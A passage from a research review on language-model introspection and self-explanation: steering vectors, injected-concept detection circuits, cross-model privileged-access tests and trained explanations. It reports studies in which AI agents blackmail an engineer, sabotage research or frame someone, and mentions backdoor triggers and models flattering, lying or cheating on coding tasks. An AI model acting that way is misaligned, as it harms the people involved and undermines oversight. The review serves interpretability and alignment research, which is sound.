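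| Change to the model | Risk | Code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large adapter on every layer | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter on one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from the rank-1 adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

For the third row, the researchers compared the model's activity with and without the adapter, found the main direction of the difference, and added that direction to the original model at a constant strength. This worked nearly as well as the adapter. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, had already argued that such fine-tuning acts much like adding one constant vector. The match is only approximate. On a task about mathematical functions, their extracted vectors matched the adapter in early layers,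 but the results varied more and generalised less well.

The table has no row for the untrained models, which makes the scores harder to judge. A separate experiment gives a rough baseline. Steering with the risk vectors on questions about code, or with the code vectors on questions about risk, produced scores of about 0.10 to 0.22. The scores also measure only what the models said about themselves, not how fully each vector reproduces the habit.

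### A common cause before the decision

Let $v$ be the vector that training adds. The model's choice between a pair of lotteries $x$ is a function $f(x,v)$, and its answer to a question $q$ about itself is another function $g(q,v)$, so changing $v$ changes both. But when the researchers ask whether the model prefers risk or safety, the prompt contains no lottery, so there is no decision to base the answer on. The answer is grounded only in the sense that it depends on $v$, which also causes the risky choices. It needn't depend on any of the steps by which $v$ leads to a particular choice.

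Training could produce this result by selecting a character. In human writing, people who love risk take gambles and say that they love risk. A model that has learned to write as such a person will do both, without examining its own choices. Bozoukov and colleagues similarly suggest that models may adopt "context-specific 'self-aware personas'".

The evidence for separate personas is that the vectors for risk and for insecure code have little in common. The cosines between them ranged from −0.27 to 0.19, and removing the code direction from a risk vector left the risk score at 0.92 or higher. This shows that the two habits have different causes, but we can infer little from it about whether the model has a single circuit for describing itself. The vectors determine what the model reports, so they would differ between the two habits even if one circuit turned them both into self-descriptions.

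Other evidence points to a more general character. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes work by Soligo and colleagues on models that had become misaligned after different kinds of fine-tuning. A direction taken from one of these models removed the misalignment in others. That would make sense if each kind of training had moved the model towards the same sort of bad character.

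Make Me Say is harder to explain this way, because no familiar type of person is defined by wanting to hear the word "ring". A vector that makes the topic of rings more prominent would be enough, since it would both draw the conversation towards rings and supply the answer when someone asks which word the model wants to hear. One of the test questions even lists ten possible words, including "ring". An obvious control is to ask the model what somebody else wants. If it answers that everyone prefers risk, or that everyone wants to hear "ring", the vector has changed the model's outlook or topic rather than specifically its description of itself. Bozoukov and colleagues do not report such a control.

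Some trained habits are too arbitrary for any character or topic to explain. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to begin its responses to 500 questions with particular words, drawn at random from a set of 50. The model then became better at predicting its first or second word when asked, though it had never been trained to make such predictions. But it may just have been giving the word it had learned for the original question, which was included in the question about its response. Naphade and colleagues describe the result in much the same way, as the model treating answers to a prompt as answers to questions about that prompt.

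Backdoors, which are habits that appear only when the prompt contains a certain trigger, such as an unusual phrase, are a better test. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* reports that Wang and colleagues found self-awareness gets weaker when training hides a behaviour behind a trigger. We would expect this if the behaviour and the report had a common cause. If the trigger activates $v$, then $v$ is absent when the question comes without the trigger, and the model has nothing to report. A model that could work out from its own weights what it would do should have less trouble. Similarly, if the bank's loan model used postcodes only for applications from one branch, it might deny using them when asked about its habits in general.

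None of these experiments includes a test like the loan model's. Such a test would leave $v$ alone and change a later step, such as how much a possible loss counts against a gamble. If the model then chose cautiously but still described itself as a risk-taker, its description would not be based on the decision.

### Adding a concept to the model's activity

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic changed a model's internal state directly instead of training it. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activity on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity on the same prompt with other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activity, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector while it answered.

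At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials. Without an injection, Anthropic's released models never claimed to detect one in 100 trials, so their true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. Opus 4.1 often reported the injection at the start of its response, before it had written anything that could have helped it guess the concept.

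To check whether injection makes the model more likely to answer yes to any question, Lindsey injected the same vectors during unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. The number of yeses did not rise. A model pushed to talk about bread might also claim a detection in order to mention bread. To test this, Lindsey used a prompt that invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. But the ability depended a lot on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the rate of yeses from 20% to 42%, and just 2 of the 50 responses suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept.

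Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and that dependence must not run through the model's own written output. Fourth, the model must represent the state as a state of its own, not merely put it into words. A model with a tendency to write "love" could complete the sentence "I am thinking about love" without recognising anything. Asking the model whether it detects a thought partly avoids this problem, since a tendency to write "bread" does not by itself make "yes" more likely. Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence and does not claim to have shown that the fourth condition holds.

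Another experiment comes closer to asking a model to explain a decision. The model had to read a sentence and give the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey filled in its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually called it an accident. Opus 4.1 did so less often if Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into its activity *before* the answer. The conversation's text was the same in both cases, so the model's claim about its intention must have depended on its earlier activity. Injecting the concept after the answer did not have a similar effect.

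Opus 4.1's claim that it had meant to say "bread" was grounded in its earlier activity, but it then invented a reason for having thought of the word. An explanation from the loan model could likewise combine a grounded claim with an invented reason.

### The circuit behind a detection

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how an open model, Gemma3-27B, detects an injection. Across 500 concepts injected at layer 37 of 62, the model reported an injection on about 39% of trials, again with no false alarms.

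They found two kinds of features involved. The first kind, which they call gates, promote the answer "No". Gates are most active when there is no injection, and they become less active as an injection grows stronger, even if the researchers reverse the vector's direction. A single feature that only rises or falls along one direction can't respond like this, so earlier features have to do part of the work. These are the evidence carriers. Each becomes more active with an injection in its own preferred direction, and each suppresses the gates. A simplified gate with two carriers shows how this works:

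$$g=\max\big(0,\;c-\max(0,s)-\max(0,-s)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the injection along one direction and $c$ is the gate's resting activity. One carrier responds when $s$ is positive and the other when it is negative, so the gate's activity falls in both cases. Gemma has hundreds of thousands of candidate carriers, and no small group of them is essential.

Interventions support this account. When Macar and colleagues set the leading gates in injected runs to their values from a run without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injected runs into ordinary ones made the model falsely report an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Switching off the carriers for the most important gate roughly doubled that gate's activity.

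Naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms. To measure naming separately, the researchers started the response with a claim of detection and let the model fill in the concept. Resetting the gates, which had removed about three quarters of the detections, lowered the success rate on this task only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection worked best with injection in the middle layers, while naming improved towards the last layers.

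None of this requires training on injected thoughts. Macar and colleagues tested versions of another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, from successive stages of its training. The original pretrained model and the version fine-tuned on example responses both often claimed to detect an injection, whether or not there was one. Reliable detection first appeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In their own training runs, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate was 14.4 percentage points after DPO and −13.5 after fine-tuning on the better responses alone. Shuffling the preferences reduced the DPO figure to 0.6. Detection did not require preference data on any particular subject.

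The negative score means that the fine-tuned model claimed an injection *less* often when there was one, so its answers already depended on the injection, though in the wrong direction. DPO partly worked by giving the model a firm default of "No". Once false alarms are near zero, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate can't be far below zero. Still, a default alone could not make the detection rate exceed the false alarm rate. The main gate's characteristic response was also much weaker in Gemma before post-training (the stages that follow pretraining), which suggests that post-training built at least part of the circuit.

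Other training can hide the ability. Removing the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Macar and colleagues suggest that learning to refuse includes learning to deny having thoughts. A model's denial that it is in some state is therefore weak evidence that it has no access to that state.

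### Noticing that something is wrong without knowing what

A model may detect an injection without identifying the injected concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections, but it named the right concept on at most 13.9% of trials. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. One would expect wrong guesses to resemble the injected concept if the models could partly read it, but these guesses did not.

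The model seems to name the concept correctly because the injection pushes its words towards that concept. In Qwen, wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the response and correct ones after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection just before the response began, Qwen still detected the injection about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often for injections in the later layers.

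This fits the circuit in Gemma fairly well. Many carriers, some specific to a concept, feed into a common set of gates, which affect only whether the model's answer is no. Any information the carriers hold about bread or volcanoes would be lost on that path.

Lederman and Mahowald also found that detection is less reliable than the absence of false alarms suggests. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say so about itself. Even at the layers where it distinguished the two, injection led it to say that it felt as though it had hands in 29% of trials at one setting, and to agree that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. It detected real injections more often than it made either of these claims, so some detections at those layers probably reflect more than a general willingness to agree. But counting every yes as a detection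 overstates how many do.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much of an injected concept's content survives. In Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues' *Latent Introspection* (2026), the injection affected only the first turn of a conversation, so the model had to rely on stored activity when it answered. Macar and colleagues report that, in that study, giving the model an accurate account of how introspection might work raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%. Stored activity also helped the model pick the injected concept from a list. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can leave a word more probable without the model recognising why, which seems right.

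A loan model with Gemma's circuit might be able to report that its processing of an application was unusual. To explain its decision, it would have to report the content of that processing, such as debt counting for more than income, which detecting an anomaly doesn't reveal. Injected vectors also never occur in ordinary use, and the weight a loan model normally gives to debt would not be an anomaly.

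### From stated principles to conduct

What a model learns to say can also affect what it does. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of text. They tested it in fictional scenarios where an AI agent could pursue its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They measured how often the model took the unethical option, averaged over the three types of scenario.

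| Added training data | Unethical option taken |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| The same, with the AI giving its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| More of the same (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

Adding reasons to the training examples helped far more than good behaviour alone. But those examples contain both the reasons and the right action, so they train statement and behaviour together. The advice data separates the two better, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only says what would be right, in an ordinary conversation. Training on this data still changed what the model did when it acted as an agent with tools in the evaluation.

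The last row shows how much this depends on what the advice says. In the rewriting step, Claude revised each response to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, advice on the same kinds of dilemma barely reduced the model's likelihood of misbehaving.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Before any fine-tuning on behaviour, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of the models' intended values. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed.

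Kutasov and colleagues explain their results largely in terms of character. They think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it from science fiction. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. We would expect this if training had tied good conduct to a particular character and the new name partly separated the model from that character.

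The common cause that can explain the risk-seeking models can also explain these. A character that gives principled advice also tends to act on principle, and training on either the advice or the actions could strengthen that character. It doesn't follow that the reasons a model states are the ones that cause its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues measured behaviour but did not trace the circuits behind it, and the reasons in their data were explanations addressed to the user.

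Changing a model's character often doesn't change its behaviour everywhere, which it should do if one character were behind everything the model says and does. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an overall judgement from Anthropic's interpretability team, made seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, and it isn't based on a single experiment that could be compared with the table.

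These results conflict less with Lindsey's remark than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on scenarios close to the test mainly improved behaviour on the test itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the evaluation, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had it. The researchers' better methods generalised further but still left a blackmail rate of 19%, which is high. Lindsey's remark is a reason to doubt that success on a few fictional scenarios extends to everything a model does.

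Narrow generalisation also limits what self-reports can reveal. Kutasov and colleagues trace the misconduct of the Claude 4 models mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations and did not carry over to tool use. People usually ask a model about its principles in conversation too, so the answer may accurately describe how the model behaves there and still be wrong about what it does as an agent.

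## Whether a model can learn to explain itself better than another model can

An observer who has seen enough of a model's behaviour can describe its habits, so a correct self-report doesn't show that the model used information the observer lacks. To test for this, researchers train models A and B on the same facts about A's behaviour, then ask both to predict what A will do in new cases. If A's predictions are better than B's, A is using something that the training data did not supply. Researchers call this advantage privileged access. The results so far conflict, in one case for the same pair of models.

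### What an advantage shows and what a tie leaves open

Let $s_{BA}$ be model B's score at predicting model A, and so on for the other pairings. A could beat B at predicting A just because A is the better predictor of any model. Researchers can rule this out by running the test in both directions and averaging the two advantages:

$$\bar\Delta=\tfrac12\big[(s_{AA}-s_{BA})+(s_{BB}-s_{AB})\big]$$

If A is $c$ points better than B at predicting any model, the first difference rises by $c$ and the second falls by $c$, so the average stays the same. It also doesn't matter if one model is easier to predict than the other, because each difference compares two predictors of the same model.

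A positive average shows that something in a model's own weights helps it predict itself, but not that the model reads the internal state that caused its behaviour. The model might work through the new case internally and report the outcome, or it might generalise from the training facts in a way that happens to match its behaviour. For example, if legal vocabulary is prominent in A's representations, that could influence both A's behaviour and its predictions of that behaviour, even if neither affects the other.

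A tie is even harder to interpret. It could arise in at least three ways:

- The self-reports come from a separate circuit that learned from the training data what to say, as B had to.
- The self-reports come from the circuit that produces the behaviour, but this circuit holds nothing that an outsider couldn't infer from the prompt and the training data.
- The model has useful information about itself, but the training was too short or too varied for it to learn to report it.

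Suppose the bank's loan model approves every applicant whose debt is less than a third of their income. A second model could learn this rule from the training data and read both figures from the application. It would explain the decisions as well as the loan model does, even if the loan model's explanations were fully grounded.

### Predicting one's own short answers

The test comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which asked models about responses they had not given. For example, a model might see the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount" and have to give the second character of its response. If it would have continued with "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". Other questions asked whether the response would be an even number, or whether it would favour the option that makes more money. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

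Each model trained on 30,000 such questions about itself, and the test used kinds of prompt that the training had left out. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Binder and colleagues then trained other models on the same number of facts about each target:

| Model being predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
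| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Models predicted themselves more accurately than other models predicted them, by about 15 points on average. More data did not remove this advantage, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, had an advantage of less than one point.

The models' probabilities are further evidence. The training data contained only each model's most likely response, not its probability. Even so, on a test with lists of animals, training a model on itself reduced the average error in its predicted probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while training on another model reduced it only to 21.3. Binder and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour. Where its responses to new prompts had changed, its predictions matched the new response 35.4% of the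 time and the old one 21.7%.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, with early layers working out what the response would be and later layers extracting its second character. If so, the prediction uses the same circuit as the behaviour. This would explain why the models failed on longer responses, such as naming the main character of a story they would write, because a model can't compose a whole story internally before answering. Binder and colleagues did not examine the models' internals to test this.

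The advantage also disappeared on the questions closest to self-explanation, which asked whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change the model's answer. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. Both beat the 50% expected from guessing. Perhaps a hint's influence depends mostly on how hard the question is, which another model can judge just as well.

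### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Predicting a response is different from saying what caused it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each choice was between two options with five attributes, and the imaginary buyer preferred the option with the higher value of

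$$U(o)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i o_i$$

where $o_i$ is the option's score on attribute $i$ and $\omega_i$ is a random weight between −100 and 100. The models saw 50 choices for each person and never saw the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then estimated the weights the models had actually learned from a further 50 choices per person, and asked the models to report them.

For GPT-4o, the reported and learned weights had a correlation of 0.54. The original GPT-4o's reports had a correlation of only 0.10 with the same learned weights, so common sense about what people want in a flat does not explain the result. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the people, which raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74. The training also raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 when the models chose for new people and had to supply the preferences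 themselves, for example when deciding which cereal Jean Valjean would buy. GPT-4o-mini gave similar results throughout.

None of this shows privileged access, because Plunkett and colleagues did not train a second model to predict the first. A second model might well have succeeded, since 50 choices are enough to estimate five weights. Another model with similar common sense might have guessed the weights for Jean Valjean's cereal. The training may also partly have taught the models how to use the scale. Plunkett and colleagues say that they did not test for introspection, and that learning to choose by certain weights may also have taught the models to report them. The choices and the reports would then have a common cause, as with the risk-seeking models.

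### Describing a model's internal activity

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* applied the cross-model test to a model's internal activity. The researchers took features from Llama-3.1-8B, each a direction in its activity, and short descriptions of the text that activates them. They trained several models to produce a feature's description when given its direction as part of the input. They then tested these models on features left out of training and on full activations, meaning Llama-3.1-8B's entire activity at one word in one layer.

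To score a description, another language model used it to predict where in a text the direction would be active. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, multiplied by 100.

| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | New features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned projection | 45.2 | 33.8 |
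| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | 36.4 | 43.3 |
| Description of the nearest training feature | 33.7 | 38.9 |

Llama-3.1-8B explained its own full activations far better than Qwen3-8B or the much larger Llama explained them. But the earlier Llama-3-8B did about as well, and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B was close behind. Models in a family with similar activity therefore share the advantage, and being the same model adds little or nothing.

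The larger Llama's results show why similar activity matters. Its layers are wider, so it needs a matrix, called a projection, to convert the smaller model's activity into its own format. It scored 12.6 when the projection started out random, and 33.8 when the researchers first trained the projection to match the two models' activity on the same text. Qwen also started from a random projection and scored 21.1, well below the score for copying the description of the most similar training feature. It evidently had trouble reading activity in another model's format. On new features, which resemble the training data more closely, the larger Llama with the trained projection did as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself.

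An outsider with enough data might overcome some of this difficulty. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached 24% to 66%. This kind of privileged access may therefore consist partly of learning faster.

The study also doesn't test whether one set of weights can both perform a task and explain how it does so. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B as the explainer and kept the original frozen as the model to be explained, so the explainer's own behaviour could change during training without affecting its score. In the feature task, the researchers supplied the activity to be described, so the explainer didn't have to find it. For the bank, this would be like training a copy of the loan model to read recordings of the original's activity. The copy could become good at this without the original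 giving a grounded explanation.

In two further tasks, the models had to predict the effects of interventions on Qwen3-8B. The first was activation patching on factual sentences, where Qwen was exactly right 64.0% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 54.1%. The second used multiple-choice questions with an added hint such as "Hint: B". The models had to say whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint and, if so, to what. Qwen was exactly right in 83.4% of cases and Llama in 58.1%. Without training, Qwen was right in only 8.9%, so any advantage it had did not show up in its reports until the researchers trained it to give them.

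### A tie on everyday behaviour

Planted hints make it easy to know what caused an answer, but they are a narrow test. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, an automated pipeline for finding causes of ordinary behaviour. It collects a model's responses to real users' prompts. A second model then picks out an unexpected behaviour, tries several edits to the prompt, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

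In one case, Gemma-3-27B described a function as returning the numbers 2 to 9 when it returns 2 to 11. The model got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, mostly because the function's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". After the pipeline renamed them "a" and "b", the model got the range wrong in only 1 of 30.

Each experiment of this type yields a claim that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by at most 15. They trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to give yes-or-no judgements on such claims about themselves, using nearly 40,000 claims for each model. They then tested both models on planted hints, which the training had not targeted. In one test, the user gave an opinion on a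 moral dilemma, and in the other, an exam question came with a cue to the answer. The table gives accuracies calculated from the reported error rates. It also includes Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training, as an outside reader of the same transcripts.

| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
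| Qwen3-8B, exam cue | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam cue | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Training helped in every case, whereas earlier training of this kind had mostly transferred only from one type of hint to another. Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy understates what it learned, because it still answered "no" too often. But Opus, an outsider with no special knowledge of either model, did better in three of the four comparisons. On the exam questions, it could use the fact that a correct answer is less likely to have depended on the cue.

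For the cross-model test, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen and, in a separate experiment, on the same number of claims about Llama. On new claims about everyday behaviour, Llama predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself, and Qwen predicted Llama as well as Llama predicted itself. All four trained models matched Opus or came close to it.

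### Conflicting results for Qwen and Llama

Karvonen and colleagues note that *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found a clear advantage on hints with what they describe as the same pair of models. They don't know why the results differ. Privileged access may be fragile, as Binder and colleagues' tie on hints also suggests, or a model may have to learn its general tendencies from the data before it can learn to use its own internal information. That first stage would be short with one type of hint, but with thousands of different behaviours, both models may still have been in it when training ended.

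Self-simulation might also explain the difference. When the answer is a single letter, a copy of Qwen can work out what it would say without the hint and compare that with what it says with the hint. Llama has to guess which questions Qwen gets wrong, and how. CHIVE's claims are about how often something happens in long responses, and a model can't simulate those responses before answering yes or no. Binder and colleagues found that self-prediction fails on long responses, which supports this account. They also found a tie on hints, which counts against it, although their models only had to predict whether the answer would change, not what it would change to.

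The cross-model tests in the two studies also used different questions, since Karvonen and colleagues tested everyday behaviour and not hints. Testing their trained models on one-letter hints would be an easy way to narrow down the causes. If Qwen beat Llama there, response length would be a likely cause of the tie on everyday behaviour. If they tied again, the cause would more likely be something about the training.

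A later result favours privileged access. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own conduct in a separate role, called the observer. The paper measures success by the chance that the observer rates a random case of misconduct above a random innocent one, so guessing scores 0.5. Across five tests, including flattery, lying and cheating on coding tasks, the observer averaged 0.907, while two larger models from other families, trained on the same data about Qwen, averaged 0.684 and 0.647.

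This gap probably exaggerates Qwen's advantage. A more capable outside model averaged 0.828 just by reading the transcripts, with no training on Qwen. The trained outside models scored much lower, so they may have been poor judges to begin with or have learned badly from the data. The comparison also ran in only one direction, so it didn't control for differences in ability. The researchers note that the observer may have learned to model Qwen's behaviour from the outside, and that their tests can't show whether it reports internal states.

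### How far trained explanations transfer

A bank might not care whether its loan model has privileged access if the model's explanations are right. But training can cover only some of the causes of a decision, so the explanations also have to be right about the causes it leaves out.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They rewarded reasoning that let a second model predict what the first would answer if the prompt were different. With planted cues, such as a professor's supposed opinion, the reasoning should admit the cue's influence when the cue changed the answer, and not otherwise. They scored this by

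$$G=\sqrt{\text{TPR}\times(1-\text{FPR})}$$

where TPR is the share of influenced answers that the second model identifies and FPR is the share of uninfluenced answers that it wrongly flags. Reasoning that always blames the cue would score zero, because both shares would be 1.

Training raised this score by 35 points. When Hase and Potts used varied changes to the question, such as asking about "least" instead of "most", the second model's accuracy rose by only 2 points. The contrast is large, though the two figures use different measures. The gains from training on cues that favour an answer also did not carry over to cues that argue against one. If the models had learned to report whatever influenced them, the direction of the influence should have mattered less. They may have learned something narrower, such as when to mention that somebody had suggested the answer.

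Karvonen and colleagues also found uneven transfer when they trained models to explain in their own words why they had done something. On planted hints, the training raised Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy at naming the hint as a cause from 0.59 to 0.68 but did not help Qwen3-8B. On everyday behaviour, the explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but misled stronger ones, because the explanations often contained specific claims that were wrong.

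Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used much simpler explanations, of a single word. For each text $x$ that a model had classified as $\hat y$, they measured how much each word $w$ mattered by hiding it:

$$I(w\mid x)=p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid x_{-w})$$

If hiding "hate" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.9 to 0.4, the word's influence is 0.5. The models were trained to name the most influential word, hide it, or replace it so that the classification would change. An explanation counted as faithful if making the change it implied altered the model's classification.

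In the larger model, which has 13 billion weights, training on the sentiment of short messages raised the share of faithful explanations from 14% to 26% when the model named a word, and from 30% to 60% when it replaced one. The 26% is better than it looks, because on a sample of the training data, even the words the researchers had selected changed the classification only 30% of the time. Training on one style of explanation usually helped with the other styles. Transfer to other tasks was weaker and mostly limited to naming words. There, training on sentiment improved the score by 7 points on judging whether one sentence follows from another and by 4 points on sorting news by topic.

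Doi and colleagues note that the trained model named different kinds of words in different tasks, such as "hate" and "love" for sentiment and "Iraq" and "Google" for news. They suggest that it may have learned a general ability to explain itself rather than a fixed trick. But an outsider could guess most of these words from the text and the task. Doi and colleagues did not train a second model to see whether it would do as well.

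## Explanations trained alongside the behaviour they describe

Training a model to explain itself also changes some of its answers, so an explanation that was right about the old answers may be wrong about the new ones. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* avoided this by having one copy of a model explain another, frozen copy. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis, Andreas and Li trained a single model both to answer and to explain its answers, and tested whether its explanations followed its answers as they changed. The training explanations described the *original* model's answers, but where the model's answers had changed, its explanations usually matched the new ones. They call this introspective coupling. A separate circuit that had learned only the content of the training explanations would have kept describing the old answers.

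### A loss built from the original model

The main experiment used the hint task from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. In this task, Qwen3-8B must predict whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would change without the hint and, if so, to which letter. The researchers got the labels by running the original model on each question with and without the hint.

They then trained the model on

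$$L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{(q,e)}\big[-\log p_\theta(e\mid q)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_x\Big[\text{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $q$ is the request for an explanation, $e$ is its label, $x$ is an ordinary question, and $p_0$ and $p_\theta$ are the probabilities that the original and current models assign. The first term is low when the model gives explanations that were correct for the original model. The second penalises answering differently from the original model, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the original model gave A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the current one gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.6)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.4)$, or about 0.23. The main runs used $\lambda=1$, and the comparison runs used $\lambda=0$, which removes the penalty.

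Both terms refer to the original model. Where the current model behaves differently, the loss gives it no credit for saying so.

### An answer that drifts and an explanation that follows

The penalty reduces drift but doesn't eliminate it. Guo and colleagues illustrate the result with a question on which the model stops following the hint:

| | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with "Hint: A" | A | B |
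| Answer without the hint | B | B |
| Correct explanation | Would change to B | Would not change |

A circuit that had learned to predict the original model's explanations would predict that the answer changes to B. The trained model predicts that the answer does not change, which is now true.

In another task, the model judged whether people who described a conflict on Reddit had behaved badly, and had to say how its verdict depended on an instruction at the start of the prompt. In a further task, it had to say whether its decision to refuse a request depended on a description of the user, such as a teacher of sex education. Among questions kept out of training where the old and current behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation fitted its current behaviour in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for moral verdicts and 63% for refusals.

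Refusals were harder for at least two reasons. The model had to predict a property of a whole written response rather than a single letter. The training data also contained almost no cases where removing the description would *cause* a refusal, and the model never learned to give that explanation.

Across all the hint questions, the explanations fitted the current model 88% of the time and the original model 78.5% of the time. If $S$ and $O$ stand for these two scores, then

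$$S-O=d\,(p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{old}}),$$

where $d$ is the share of questions on which the two models call for different explanations, and $p_{\text{new}}$ and $p_{\text{old}}$ are the shares of those questions on which the explanation fits the current and the original model. With $p_{\text{new}}=0.79$ and $p_{\text{old}}$ at most 0.21, a gap of 9.5 points means that $d$ was between 12% and 16%. The finding therefore rests on a fairly small part of the test.

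Guo and colleagues tested whether the trained model's behaviour had simply become more regular and so easier to describe. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B to answer like the trained model and to explain the trained model's answers correctly. The copy got 78.5% of the explanations right, compared with 88% for the trained model, even though only the copy had learned from labels that described the trained model. The researchers also found coupling in four other models, the largest with 32 billion weights. Without explanation training, Qwen3-8B got only 14% to 18% of its explanations right on the three tasks, even with examples in the prompt.

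When the researchers removed the penalty, the pattern reversed, and explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. The model's behaviour also drifted much further from the original's. During training on hints, the penalised model settled at matching both of the original's answers, with and without the hint, on about 86% of questions, while the unpenalised model fell to about 54%.

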